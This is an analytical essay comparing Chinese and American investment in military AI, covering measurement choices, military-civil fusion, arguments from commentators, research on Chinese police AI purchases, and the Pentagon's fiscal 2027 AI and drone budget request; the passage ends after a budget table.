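# Would China direct more talent and capital to military AI than the United States? The comparison and the effect of cloud partnerships

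## The question and what counts as military AI

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces or military intelligence agencies buy, build or adapt for their own use. It includes software that finds vehicles in satellite images, language models that summarise intelligence reports, planning tools for commanders, and programs that let a drone steer itself. China and the United States have the world's two largest military budgets and two strongest AI industries, so most comparisons of military AI are between them. People often claim that China will direct more talent and capital to it, because an authoritarian government can tell engineers and investors what to work on, while a democratic one has to persuade or pay them.

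Whether that is right depends on what "more" refers to. People on both sides of the argument tend to run four questions together:

- Which government has the power to direct more AI researchers and money into military work?
- Which government actually does so?
- Does "more" mean a larger total, or a larger share of what the country has?
- Whose forces end up with more AI that they can use?

The answer can depend on what is measured. A law that obliges companies to help the army is evidence of the government's power over them, but it doesn't show how many engineers work on army projects. A signed contract is evidence of effort, though the software may never reach a unit in the field. A country with a small AI industry can also devote a much larger share of it to the military than its rival does and still employ fewer people on the work.

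### Three ways of counting

A targeting program clearly counts as military AI, but it is less clear whether the data centre that runs it or the drone that carries it should count too. Analysts mostly use one of three counts. The narrow count includes only models and AI software. The middle count adds data, computing and command software, and the broad count also adds drones and other autonomous vehicles.

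Each count has a flaw. The narrow count leaves out the chips and data that every model needs. The middle count can include servers used mostly for ordinary office work, though the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) similarly combines AI and joint command and control in a single budget total. That total, as MeriTalk reported, also supports the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting program. The broad count includes airframes, engines and explosives, and human pilots fly many drones by radio. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 was the first to give autonomy its own section. Only about a tenth of that money was for software, and most of the rest was for aircraft, according to the breakdown in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*.

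An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Two countries spend the following amounts in a year, in any unit of money:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Models and AI software | 6 | 3 |
| Data, computing and command software | 10 | 5 |
| Drones and other autonomous vehicles | 4 | 22 |
| Narrow count | 6 | 3 |
| Middle count | 16 | 8 |
| Broad count | 20 | 30 |

Country A spends twice as much as country B on the narrow and middle counts, but B spends 50% more than A on the broad count. An analyst could therefore make either country come out ahead by choosing which count to use, without misstating any figure.

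Real budgets have the same property. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) has separate lines for a set of AI projects ($0.5 billion), AI infrastructure ($46 billion) and drones ($53.6 billion), but the drone line also pays for leased logistics sites and defences against drones. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) also has a heading for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems", which is the broadest official category and even looser.

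Studies of China use their own definitions of military AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the largest public study of Chinese military AI purchases. It counts any contract that might involve AI software, hardware that could carry or enable it (such as autonomous vehicles and specialised chips), or the collection and labelling of data, but excludes medical systems. This definition is close to the broad count, so comparing the study's Chinese total with a narrow American one makes China look bigger than it is.

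### Resources, share and conversion

A simple model keeps the four questions apart:

usable military AI = national AI resources × military share × conversion rate

National AI resources are everything a country has for AI, both civilian and military. The military share is the fraction used for military purposes. The conversion rate is the amount of usable AI that armed forces get from each unit of military effort, after failed projects, security approvals, poor data and other obstacles. The formula can compare the two countries but cannot give an absolute figure for either, because there is no unit for "usable military AI".

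Money and people have to be compared separately, because a country may be far behind in capital and nearly level in engineers. Adding the two results together would count engineers twice, since much of the money is their pay.

To find the point at which a smaller country draws level with a larger one, write R for resources, s for share and c for conversion, and set the two products equal:

R(small) × s(small) × c(small) = R(large) × s(large) × c(large)

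Rearranging gives the ratio of shares that the smaller country needs:

s(small) / s(large) = [R(large) / R(small)] × [c(large) / c(small)]

If both countries convert effort equally well, the last bracket is 1 and only relative size matters. A country with one tenth of its rival's resources then needs ten times the share to match it. If the rival puts 3 per cent of its AI workers on military projects, the smaller country needs 30 per cent. It needs only 15 per cent if it converts effort twice as well as the rival, and 60 per cent if it converts half as well. Because no share can exceed 100 per cent, the smaller country cannot catch up at equal conversion once the larger country's share passes 10 per cent.

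Suppose the larger country has 100,000 AI workers and assigns 2 per cent of them, or 2,000 people, to military projects. The smaller country has 10,000 and assigns 12 per cent, or 1,200 people, which is six times the share but a smaller total. If each of those 1,200 produces twice as much usable AI as a military AI worker in the larger country, the smaller country is ahead in capability, by 2,400 to 2,000. Either country could therefore be said to "do more", depending on the measure.

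The model is crude in at least two ways. It treats conversion as a constant, but an army that doubles its AI effort will probably start with the most promising projects and get less from later ones. It also assumes that military AI comes from military effort, which is often false. If investors pay $1 billion to train a model for the general public and a defence agency then pays $10 million to use it, only the $10 million belongs in the military share, though the agency also benefits from the $1 billion. The formula counts that benefit as a very high conversion rate, but a comparison of military spending alone misses it. In a cloud partnership, an agency makes this kind of purchase by using a commercial model that a cloud company hosts in a government-approved environment. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run, offers a similar saving to any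 army, including China's.

### China: the party's army and its suppliers

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Their traditional suppliers are large state-owned groups, such as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation and the weapons maker NORINCO, together with universities and institutes that have worked for the military for decades. Much of China's AI talent works elsewhere, in private technology companies and civilian universities. The policy of military-civil fusion aims to give the PLA access to this talent by joining the civilian and defence sectors so that technology, people and money can move between them.

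Military-civil fusion grew out of a policy that worked largely in the opposite direction. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration, which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods. The first priority, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, was to build up the civilian economy after the damage of the Mao years. Hu Jintao used the newer term, fusion, in his report to the 2007 party congress. *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that fusion calls for closer coordination and comprehensive integration of the two sectors, which the old policy had only combined.

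Xi gave military-civil fusion its present standing. Eight years after Hu's report, the Central Military Commission made it an official military strategy. In January 2017, a Politburo meeting announced a central commission to run it. Jamestown Foundation's *Military-Civil Fusion* treats the announcement as part of a national push that already shaped local economic planning and company strategy. Xi chaired the new commission's third meeting in March 2018, where he stressed lowering barriers between the commercial economy and the defence industry, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies*.

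A good part of China's military-civil fusion is closer to market reform than to a standing order to every Chinese company. One of its main elements changes procurement rules so that civilian firms can compete for defence contracts, and McFaul and colleagues judge that a decade of such reforms has had mixed success. Some of the ideas are borrowed from American practice. Chinese officials have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues could not establish why, but they think the aims for the defence sector are the same as before.

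Fusion concerns where the PLA gets its technology, and intelligentization is the PLA's term for building AI and related technologies into how it fights. Chinese officers present it as the latest stage in a sequence. Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, wrote in a *People's Daily* article, translated in Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, that the army had pursued mechanization from the 1950s and "informatization", meaning networks and digital systems, from the 1990s. Xi then added the intelligent stage. A defence white paper of July 2019 placed intelligentized warfare "on the horizon". The government had still not published an official definition when the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, examined the concept, and analysts have had to work from Chinese researchers' descriptions.

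China's five-year plan for 2026–30, which its legislature adopted in March 2026, prioritises the PLA's shift to "intelligentised" warfare and emphasises AI, unmanned systems and information networks, according to Nishanth P in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers for *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They found, however, a growing recognition among PLA decision-makers that integrating AI means overcoming major challenges and could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit, both of which are concerns about conversion in the model's terms.

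### The United States: agencies, Congress and private developers

The main American buyers are the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which overlap because the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, while the Central Intelligence Agency is not. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes one annual bill that funds both the Pentagon and the intelligence community. The bill's headline total therefore does not separate military from civilian intelligence.

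The president proposes a budget but Congress decides what to fund, which limits how fast an American administration can redirect money. In its 2027 request, the administration put its AI infrastructure and drone money into a part of the budget that depends on a "reconciliation" bill, which can pass the Senate by simple majority. Insinna (2026) reported in *'Not an option'* that by June 2026 two of the most senior Republican senators on spending, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted such a bill would pass. The Senate committee's own draft adds $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, a small fraction of what the administration wanted for drones.

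Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies belong to private shareholders and get their money from investors and customers. The Pentagon is one of their many customers, and the companies can choose whether to bid for its work and negotiate the terms.

### Why the evidence is uneven

Countries have no agreed standard for reporting military spending. China publishes one defence budget figure a year and little about how the money is divided. ChinaPower Project's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (2015, updated September 2026) cites a Pentagon estimate that real spending may be 32 to 63 per cent above the official figure. When the total is that uncertain, any figure for AI alone can only be guesswork. The best substitute is the PLA's published contract notices, of which McFaul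 and colleagues collected 2,857. They warn that the notices exclude classified purchases, almost certainly understate total purchases, and may not be representative of them.

The United States publishes far more than China. Its budget requests list individual programmes, its auditors report publicly to Congress, and court filings in contract disputes between companies and the government are mostly public. These records still need interpretation. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) shows how widely one year's autonomy money was scattered. The 2027 request has a $2.4 billion line for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" whose details are classified. The Pentagon's first inventory of its AI projects, sent to Congress in 2021, left out classified work and anything paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, because the department could not yet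 track its AI spending in that detail (Nextgov, *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports*, 2022).

The published figures also measure different things. An American budget request is what an administration hopes to get, and Congress may cut it. A Chinese award notice records a purchase the PLA has agreed to make, but an unknown number of other purchases are secret. Comparing the two without adjustment will exaggerate the American lead.

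The people working on military AI are harder to count than the money spent on it, even in the United States, the more open of the two countries. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which of its posts required AI skills.

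## The argument that an authoritarian state can direct more

Few of the people who expect China to put more into military AI have counted engineers or added up budgets. Most of them reason from China's form of government. Assembled from its various versions, the argument runs:

1. An authoritarian government can set national priorities without winning votes for them.
2. It controls or influences most of the country's capital.
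3. Companies and researchers cannot safely refuse its requests.
4. AI that they develop for civilian purposes also has military uses.
5. A larger share of the country's AI talent and capital therefore reaches the military than in a democracy.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because the premises about priorities, capital and refusal show only what a government can do, not what it does. A government that could move every AI engineer in the country into weapons work might still prefer most of them to build factory robots. The argument needs a further premise, that the leadership wants military AI more than the other things the same people could be making. Xi's support for military-civil fusion is some evidence of that, but his government also wants economic growth and a well-equipped police.

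Directing a larger share of engineers and money to military AI also doesn't guarantee that China will have more of them in total, though people often take the conclusion to mean that it will.

The premise about civilian AI also fits poorly with the others. If civilian AI is easy to adapt, Chinese and American forces can both wait for industry to build it, and a government has less need to direct anyone.

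### Who makes the argument

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has come closest to making the claim in these terms. In an essay of early 2025 supporting export controls on AI chips, he imagined a future in which China obtained millions of chips and its AI systems matched those of the United States. Even then, he wrote, "China could direct more talent, capital, and focus" to military applications. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes this passage. In the longer extract in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he adds that this advantage and China's industrial base could help it to "a commanding lead".

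Amodei hedged his claim with "could" and "seems likely", and he was describing a future that he wanted export controls to prevent. He also assumed that the two countries had equally good AI, which makes a larger share of talent and capital more likely to mean a larger total. But countries with equally good AI systems can still have very different numbers of engineers. He made the point in passing, while arguing for export controls on chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

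His other essays make different arguments. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes the strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as depending on democracies keeping a lead in AI and using it to draw autocracies into nonaggression. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei put the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about, because China combines strong AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. He also placed China second to the United States in AI and several years behind it in producing frontier chips in quantity. That essay is mainly about how a government might misuse powerful AI, and its account of the threat doesn't depend on what share of engineers works for the army. It also explains why Anthropic thinks it important to supply American defence and intelligence agencies, which is also part of the company's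 business. A critic in Current Affairs called Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" for sorting countries into good democracies and bad autocracies.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner discusses the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He argues that China could build larger computing clusters than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacks. His main evidence is that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity generating capacity as the whole United States has. In the model's terms, this is a claim about national resources, and he does not settle how China would divide them between civilian and military work. The claim is also conditional, because he describes what the party would do once it "wakes up" to the technology, which implies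 that in 2024 it had not yet used its power. He concedes that Beijing may turn out to be incompetent or may stifle AI with regulation, though he "wouldn't count on it". He later founded an AI investment fund that, according to a profile from Aalborg University, manages more than $1.5 billion.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, gives the fullest account of the premise about capital. In a September 2024 article for Project Syndicate, she argued that authoritarian governments can coordinate resources and direct them towards innovation, especially through state-owned companies and sovereign wealth funds. She says the Chinese state makes AI policy and also supplies, buys and invests in AI. Her leading example, though, is the United Arab Emirates, where a state-funded institute built the Falcon language model. She attributes much of the authoritarian advantage to surveillance, which creates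 demand for AI and provides data to train it. She discusses AI in general and does not mention armed forces.

In October 2021, Nicolas Chaillan, who had resigned that year as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had already lost the AI contest. He said Google was reluctant to work with the Pentagon, while Chinese companies were obliged to work with Beijing. He was a frustrated insider, complaining mainly about American slowness.

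The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, also warned that the United States could fall behind its rivals without a whole-of-nation effort, according to the summary of its 2021 final report in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which all sell cloud services to the government.

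In testimony to a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) made a narrower claim, that China invests heavily in energy, talent and computing power and meaningfully lags only in computing. If he is right, China's pool of engineers is not meaningfully smaller than the American one, so directing a larger share of it to military AI would mean directing more engineers. The same would not necessarily be true of chips, because China has less computing power to direct.

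### Setting priorities without votes

A government that faces no elections can hold to a plan for decades, but it still has to find out whether the plan is working. Officials who fear for their careers tend to report success, and a leader who hears only good news can keep talented people on the wrong project for years. In the United States, hostile legislators and journalists slow weapons programmes, but they also help a president learn when one has failed.

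Defenders of the argument can reply that a leader doesn't need good information to see that AI matters. Foreign companies publish what their models can do, and the war in Ukraine has shown what drones can do. Some bad news evidently gets through as well, since the RAND researchers found PLA decision-makers increasingly aware of how hard AI is to integrate. This reply holds for setting the broad priority, but much less for choosing which of fifty drone projects to cancel. Poor information therefore mainly harms conversion, and an army that absorbs a large share of the country's AI talent can still waste it.

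The armed forces can resist even a clear order from the top. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, recall that many European states failed to copy Napoleon's mass armies, even after his victories, because such armies threatened the hierarchy within their own forces. The US Air Force favoured crewed bombers and adopted intercontinental ballistic missiles only under direct pressure from President Eisenhower. This supports the view that firm leadership can overcome a reluctant service, but Eisenhower was an elected president, so this power isn't unique to autocracies.

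### Capital that the state can steer

Economists have long doubted that governments invest well. Officials risk other people's money and can keep a failing company alive because of its connections. When the central government announces a priority, every province has a reason to start its own program. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) cites eight studies for the conventional view that authoritarian institutions mostly harm innovation, but argues that data from government surveillance could offset some of that harm in AI.

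The usual reply is that building at scale involves waste, and that China's electricity grid shows what can be achieved despite it. A better, more technical reply is that the argument is about how much talent and capital reaches the military, and money the army wastes has still reached it. Misallocation reduces how much capability these resources produce, but not the share that goes to the military.

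State direction can, however, reduce total investment. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI investment and the military gets 5 per cent, or 5 units. The government then doubles the military share to 10 per cent, but its methods scare investors and total investment falls to 50. The military still gets 5 units, and the civilian industry it will later depend on is half the size. Whether investors react this way depends on how they expect the government to treat them. A government that pays well for what it takes might attract investment instead.

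### Companies that cannot refuse

A government can order a company to take on a project but can't easily make it do the project well. Johansen and Kruck (2025) build a theory on this problem in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*. Governments want private AI experts to be highly competent and also want to control them, but these aims conflict. Highly competent companies are hard to supervise, and strict supervision damages the independence and efficiency that made them useful.

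Control can fail through "shirking", when a company makes a poor effort, or through "slippage", when it develops or uses the technology in ways the government doesn't want, for example by letting it reach a rival state. According to Johansen and Kruck, two pressures determine how a government responds. Fast technological change makes private companies' competence more valuable, and strong geopolitical competition makes control more urgent.

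| | Moderate geopolitical competition | Strong geopolitical competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | The state and companies pool their resources | The state builds its own capacity and relies less on companies |
| **Strong technological change** | The state encourages voluntary guidelines and writes flexible contracts | The state imposes strict rules, with monitoring and penalties |

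Johansen and Kruck trace all four approaches in American policy on autonomous weapons over recent decades. Each approach required policymakers to give up something they wanted, so they kept reforming the system and no approach lasted.

Their evidence is American, and they expect the trade-off in advanced democratic military powers generally. They say it disappears only where the private sector has too little competence to draw on or the state has too little interest in control. China has capable private AI companies and a government very interested in controlling them, so the trade-off should apply there too. A Chinese company that is afraid to refuse the PLA can still assign it second-best engineers and keep the best for products that make money. The PLA may struggle to notice, because most of the people who could judge the engineers' work are employed by the company.

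Defenders have several answers. A supplier that wants another contract has a reason to perform, and many engineers are patriots. The PLA can also give its most sensitive work to state-owned groups and military institutes. Or the government can leave companies alone in normal times, so that they stay competent, and compel them only in a crisis. This last answer is the most persuasive, but it concedes part of the original claim, because a power the government holds in reserve doesn't move anyone into military work today.

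The argument also depends on American companies refusing more often, and some evidence contradicts that. Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for his thesis and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. Contract law and procurement practice were among the most significant obstacles. The firms preferred quick, negotiated agreements that let them revise a product as they went, and disliked fixed requirements and rules unknown in the commercial market. This suggests that the Pentagon could get more help from industry by changing how it contracts, without compelling anyone. However, firms that agree to discuss defence contracts may be friendlier to the Pentagon than the rest, and Bowne finished the thesis in February 2023, before frontier language models became important to the armed forces.

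Engineers' willingness to do military work may also come to matter less. Amodei points out that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. He is writing about repression, but the same would hold for research. If AI systems do more of the weapons design, both governments will need fewer willing engineers, and the power to order people to do the work will matter less.

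### Civilian AI and the rival customer

Code and chips can move from a civilian product to a military one fairly easily, but data often can't. Footage from Chinese streets, for example, can help train a model to recognise faces but is of little use for recognising submarines. Daniels and Chang suggest that data-hungry algorithms may favour authoritarian states, which already record their own populations in detail. They also stress that owning a lot of sensors isn't enough, because for many military uses someone has to structure, label and clean the data. Combining data from many platforms will be very hard for most armed forces, and an enemy may also tamper with it to corrupt what a model learns.

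Defenders can reply that skills transfer even where data does not. An engineer who has spent five years on street cameras knows a lot about computer vision and could plausibly learn to work on drone footage, but so could one who has spent five years on self-driving cars in California.

The police in an authoritarian state also buy AI. Qi argues in *AI Favors Autocracy, But Democracies Can Still Fight Back* that autocratic leaders tend to focus on keeping and strengthening their own power. Such a leader may fear protests at home more than a rival's military. Not having to answer to voters would then help the leader direct AI talent to the security services at least as much as to the army, and the two would compete for some of the same engineers. Alternatively, police contracts could fund companies and skills that the army uses later.

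### The "AI-tocracy" research

The most detailed research on Chinese state purchases and AI companies concerns the police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local unrest leads Chinese authorities to buy facial-recognition AI, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the suppliers become more innovative.

The researchers used GDELT, a database built from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for sales by 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other domestic security bodies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. To measure innovation, they counted the new software products and major upgrades that companies registered with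 the government.

Unrest and police spending might rise together for some other reason, such as fast local growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time. They also used local weather, such as thunder and rain, to predict unrest. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, the weather affects whether a protest takes place locally that day, but it is not in itself a reason to buy facial recognition. Using the predicted unrest therefore gives a better test of whether unrest causes the spending. The table gives the main results, some in standard deviations, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies.

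| Question | What Beraja and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Do police buy more AI after unrest? | Unrest one standard deviation higher led to purchases 0.20 standard deviations higher in the next quarter, or 0.35 to 0.38 using the weather |
| Does the AI reduce unrest? | A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter |
| Do suppliers innovate more? | About 10 more software products within two years of a first contract after unrest (48.6%), of which about five were commercial |
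| Do suppliers start to export? | They were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points likelier to begin than companies with other government contracts |

The best-supported finding is that purchases follow unrest. The effect of AI on later unrest is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in some versions of the analysis but not in others. AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies bought had no clear effect on unrest, which supports the idea that the police systems themselves affected it.

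The finding on innovation depends partly on whether the comparison adjusts for company size and contract value. Two years after a first contract in a place with recent unrest, police suppliers had gained about ten more products than companies with other kinds of government contract. With the adjustment, the difference falls to about four and is no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues think the adjustment removes part of the real effect, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a company. The adjusted estimate is statistically significant when they use the weather to predict unrest.

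The research weakens the objection that state money under an autocracy must crowd out useful work. Suppliers wrote more commercial software, and companies without contracts didn't suffer noticeably. But the research offers little support for the premise that Chinese companies can't refuse government work. Beraja and colleagues stress that property is insecure in China, citing the entrepreneur Jack Ma, who they say was detained for months after he angered the party. Yet the companies in their data appear to have gained revenue and access to police data from government work, so the state had no need to force them.

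Army contracts would probably not have the same effect. A company that trains a model on police footage can reuse what it learns in a product for shops, but recordings of foreign submarines are secret and have few commercial uses. It is also unclear from the research whether police orders take talent away from the army. Beraja and colleagues studied only facial recognition, so they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether its growth came at the expense of other kinds of AI, several of which an army needs.

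### The case for democracies

The opposite argument is that open economies produce more AI in total, because investors expect to keep their profits and researchers can say that a fashionable idea is wrong. On this view, a democracy can also direct an enormous share of its AI resources to defence once voters feel threatened.

Historical evidence only partly supports the claim about openness. Beraja and colleagues point to Soviet aerospace and to chemical engineering in imperial Germany as advanced fields that flourished without democracy. Both regimes funded the technology because it gave them political power. Military AI fits this pattern very well. An autocracy could therefore be worse than a democracy at innovation in general and still be good at military innovation.

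The political scientist David Lake argued in 1992 that democratic governments take less from their citizens for private gain, so their economies grow larger, and that their citizens support a war effort more willingly. The best historical example of democratic mobilisation is the United States in the Second World War. Military spending rose from under 2 per cent of national output in 1940 to more than a third in 1943, and the project to build an atomic bomb employed more than 100,000 people at its height.

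Japan shows how this affects a smaller rival. Daniels and Chang note that in 1938 it had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, yet it still built a navy that challenged the American one. If both countries converted spending into military power equally well, Japan had to spend ten times the American share of national product to keep up. Matching an American share of 2 per cent would take 20 per cent of Japan's product, which was a heavy burden but a possible one. Matching a share of one third would take more than three times Japan's entire product, so Japan could compete only while the United States chose to spend little.

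Democracies have also directed technology without a world war. The United States founded the research agency now called DARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, and the agency's work led to the internet. Beraja and colleagues add the examples of Israel's military-backed technology sector and the French state's nuclear engineering programmes.

These cases don't settle the matter. The United States was much larger than Japan as well as more democratic, and its size may explain most of the result. Michael Desch, another political scientist, argued in 2002 that regime type hardly affects who wins wars after accounting for such advantages. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued that democracies do tend to win, because they choose their wars better and their soldiers perform better, but found little sign that democracies mobilise their economies more fully. Autocracies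 can mobilise too. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union spent a much larger share of its output on its armed forces than the United States did.

The most serious difficulty for the case is that the American effort came late. In 1940, with war under way in Europe and Asia, the United States was spending very little on its military, and the steepest rise came after Japan attacked it. If a contest in AI brings no such shock, voters may never demand a similar effort. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months in superintelligence could be decisive, in which case a democracy that waited for an attack would be too late. Daniels and Chang expect the shift to AI to take decades, as industrialisation did. A late start would then do much less harm, and the country with the larger AI industry would have time to use it.

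## Budget evidence: defence spending and the civilian capital behind it

A military's budget limits what it can spend on AI, and the American budget is much larger than China's. In March 2026 China announced a defence budget of RMB 1.91 trillion ($276.7 billion), a rise of 7 per cent, according to the ChinaPower Project. The Trump administration asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

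Most outside analysts think China spends more than it announces. The official budget for 2025 was about $246.5 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated the real total at $335.5 billion and the International Institute for Strategic Studies at $341 billion, both a little over a third higher. The Pentagon's range of 32 to 63 per cent above the official figure implies $365 billion to $451 billion for 2026. In 2002 the Pentagon thought real spending might be as much as four times the announced budget, so the disagreement has narrowed a lot.

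The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement* cites SIPRI's figure of $954 billion for US defence spending in 2025. That is 2.8 times SIPRI's figure for China.

Converting yuan to dollars at the market rate understates what China's defence budget buys, because soldiers and engineers cost less there. Analysts can adjust for this difference, but they can easily adjust too much. Some have put China's spending at $700 billion, close to the American defence budget. Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham argue in *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) that such estimates rest on flawed price adjustments and on unbalanced accounting for items outside the official budget. They estimate that China's spending in 2024 was $471 billion, twice the official budget but about 36 per cent of comparable American spending.

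While urging Congress to approve his budget on 2 December 2026, President Trump wrote that China was spending more than $4 trillion on its armed forces, including subsidies, according to The Asian Age's *Need $1.5 Trillion Military Budget to Match China* (2026). That is about 12 times SIPRI's estimate and nearly six times the $700 billion that Fravel and colleagues consider exaggerated.

### Who buys more equipment

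Two days after Trump's post, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) first reported an estimate that the PLA spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. The estimate comes from the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, which calculated that China moved ahead in 2022, by about $3 billion. The group attributes this to the Pentagon spending most of its money on operating and maintaining existing forces, while China puts a larger share into new weapons.

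The $158 billion is an estimate of what it would cost the United States to buy comparable systems, not what China paid. ChinaTechNews's *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026) attributes this explanation to Jackie Deal, the group's founder. If a Chinese shipyard builds a frigate for $400 million and an American yard would charge $1 billion for a similar one, this method counts $1 billion. The method is reasonable for valuing an arsenal but poor for measuring how much capital a government has directed to it, because a country with cheap shipyards gets a higher figure without spending more. In terms of the first section's model, it mixes spending with conversion.

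The $6 billion lead is also small. It is less than 4 per cent of $158 billion, so it disappears if the group priced Chinese weapons about 4 per cent too high. It would be very hard for outsiders to price a weapon that no American company makes to within 4 per cent.

Consultancies like this one sell analysis of military threats, which gives them some interest in finding large ones. Deal calls China a "veritable hornet's nest". Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argued in 2022 that some studies overstate China's military capabilities, but he was not responding to this estimate. The published figures don't separate AI from ships and missiles. They suggest that China can buy a lot of hardware with a smaller budget, which matters much more for drones than for software.

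### What the Pentagon asked for

The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request contains two large sums for AI and autonomy. One is $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era effort to acquire thousands of cheap drones. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, so the request is about 240 times as large, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

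That comparison exaggerates the growth, because most of the Pentagon's money for autonomy was previously in other accounts. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) puts the 2027 figure for autonomy, drones and the logistics to support them at $53.6 billion. The categories may not match exactly, but the increase is much closer to fourfold than to 240-fold.

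Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, described DAWG as a "pathfinder" that tests companies' products and gives the companies feedback as they work. The armed services will run many of the resulting programmes. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said the office would buy a series of improving designs rather than a single one. He gave this as the reason for requesting research money, which can pay for some equipment but not usually for large numbers of one item.

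Analysts can easily count some of the drone money twice. DAWG's $54.6 billion includes the $53.6 billion that budget documents list as the Drone Dominance initiative. MeriTalk also reports $20.6 billion for defences against drones, of which $14.4 billion belongs to Drone Dominance. Adding the Drone Dominance and drone defence figures gives $74.2 billion, but on MeriTalk's breakdown the total without double counting is $59.8 billion.

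The second large sum is $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, which links sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Most of it, $46 billion, would pay for a "sovereign AI arsenal", which *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes as a multi-year investment in AI infrastructure. Another $6.8 billion would put AI into the department's platforms, systems and workflows, using both its own technology and commercial products. The remaining $5.7 billion is presumably mostly for command and control.

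Much of the arsenal is hardware. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the Pentagon wants to buy AI supercomputers and build highly secure data centres. FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal* puts that plan at $29.5 billion. The budget's procurement tables also list $4.2 billion for Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, which had no money in either of the two previous years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. Both sums appear to be included in the $46 billion.

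Sorting the request into the three counts gives very different totals.

| Part of the fiscal 2027 request | Amount ($ billion) | Narrowest count that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Putting AI into platforms, systems and workflows | 6.8 | Narrow |
| AI arsenal | 46.0 | Middle |
| Rest of the AI and joint command heading | 5.7 | Middle |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 54.6 | Broad |
| **Narrow total** | **6.8** | |
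| **Middle total** | **58.5** | |
| **Broad total** | **113.1** | |

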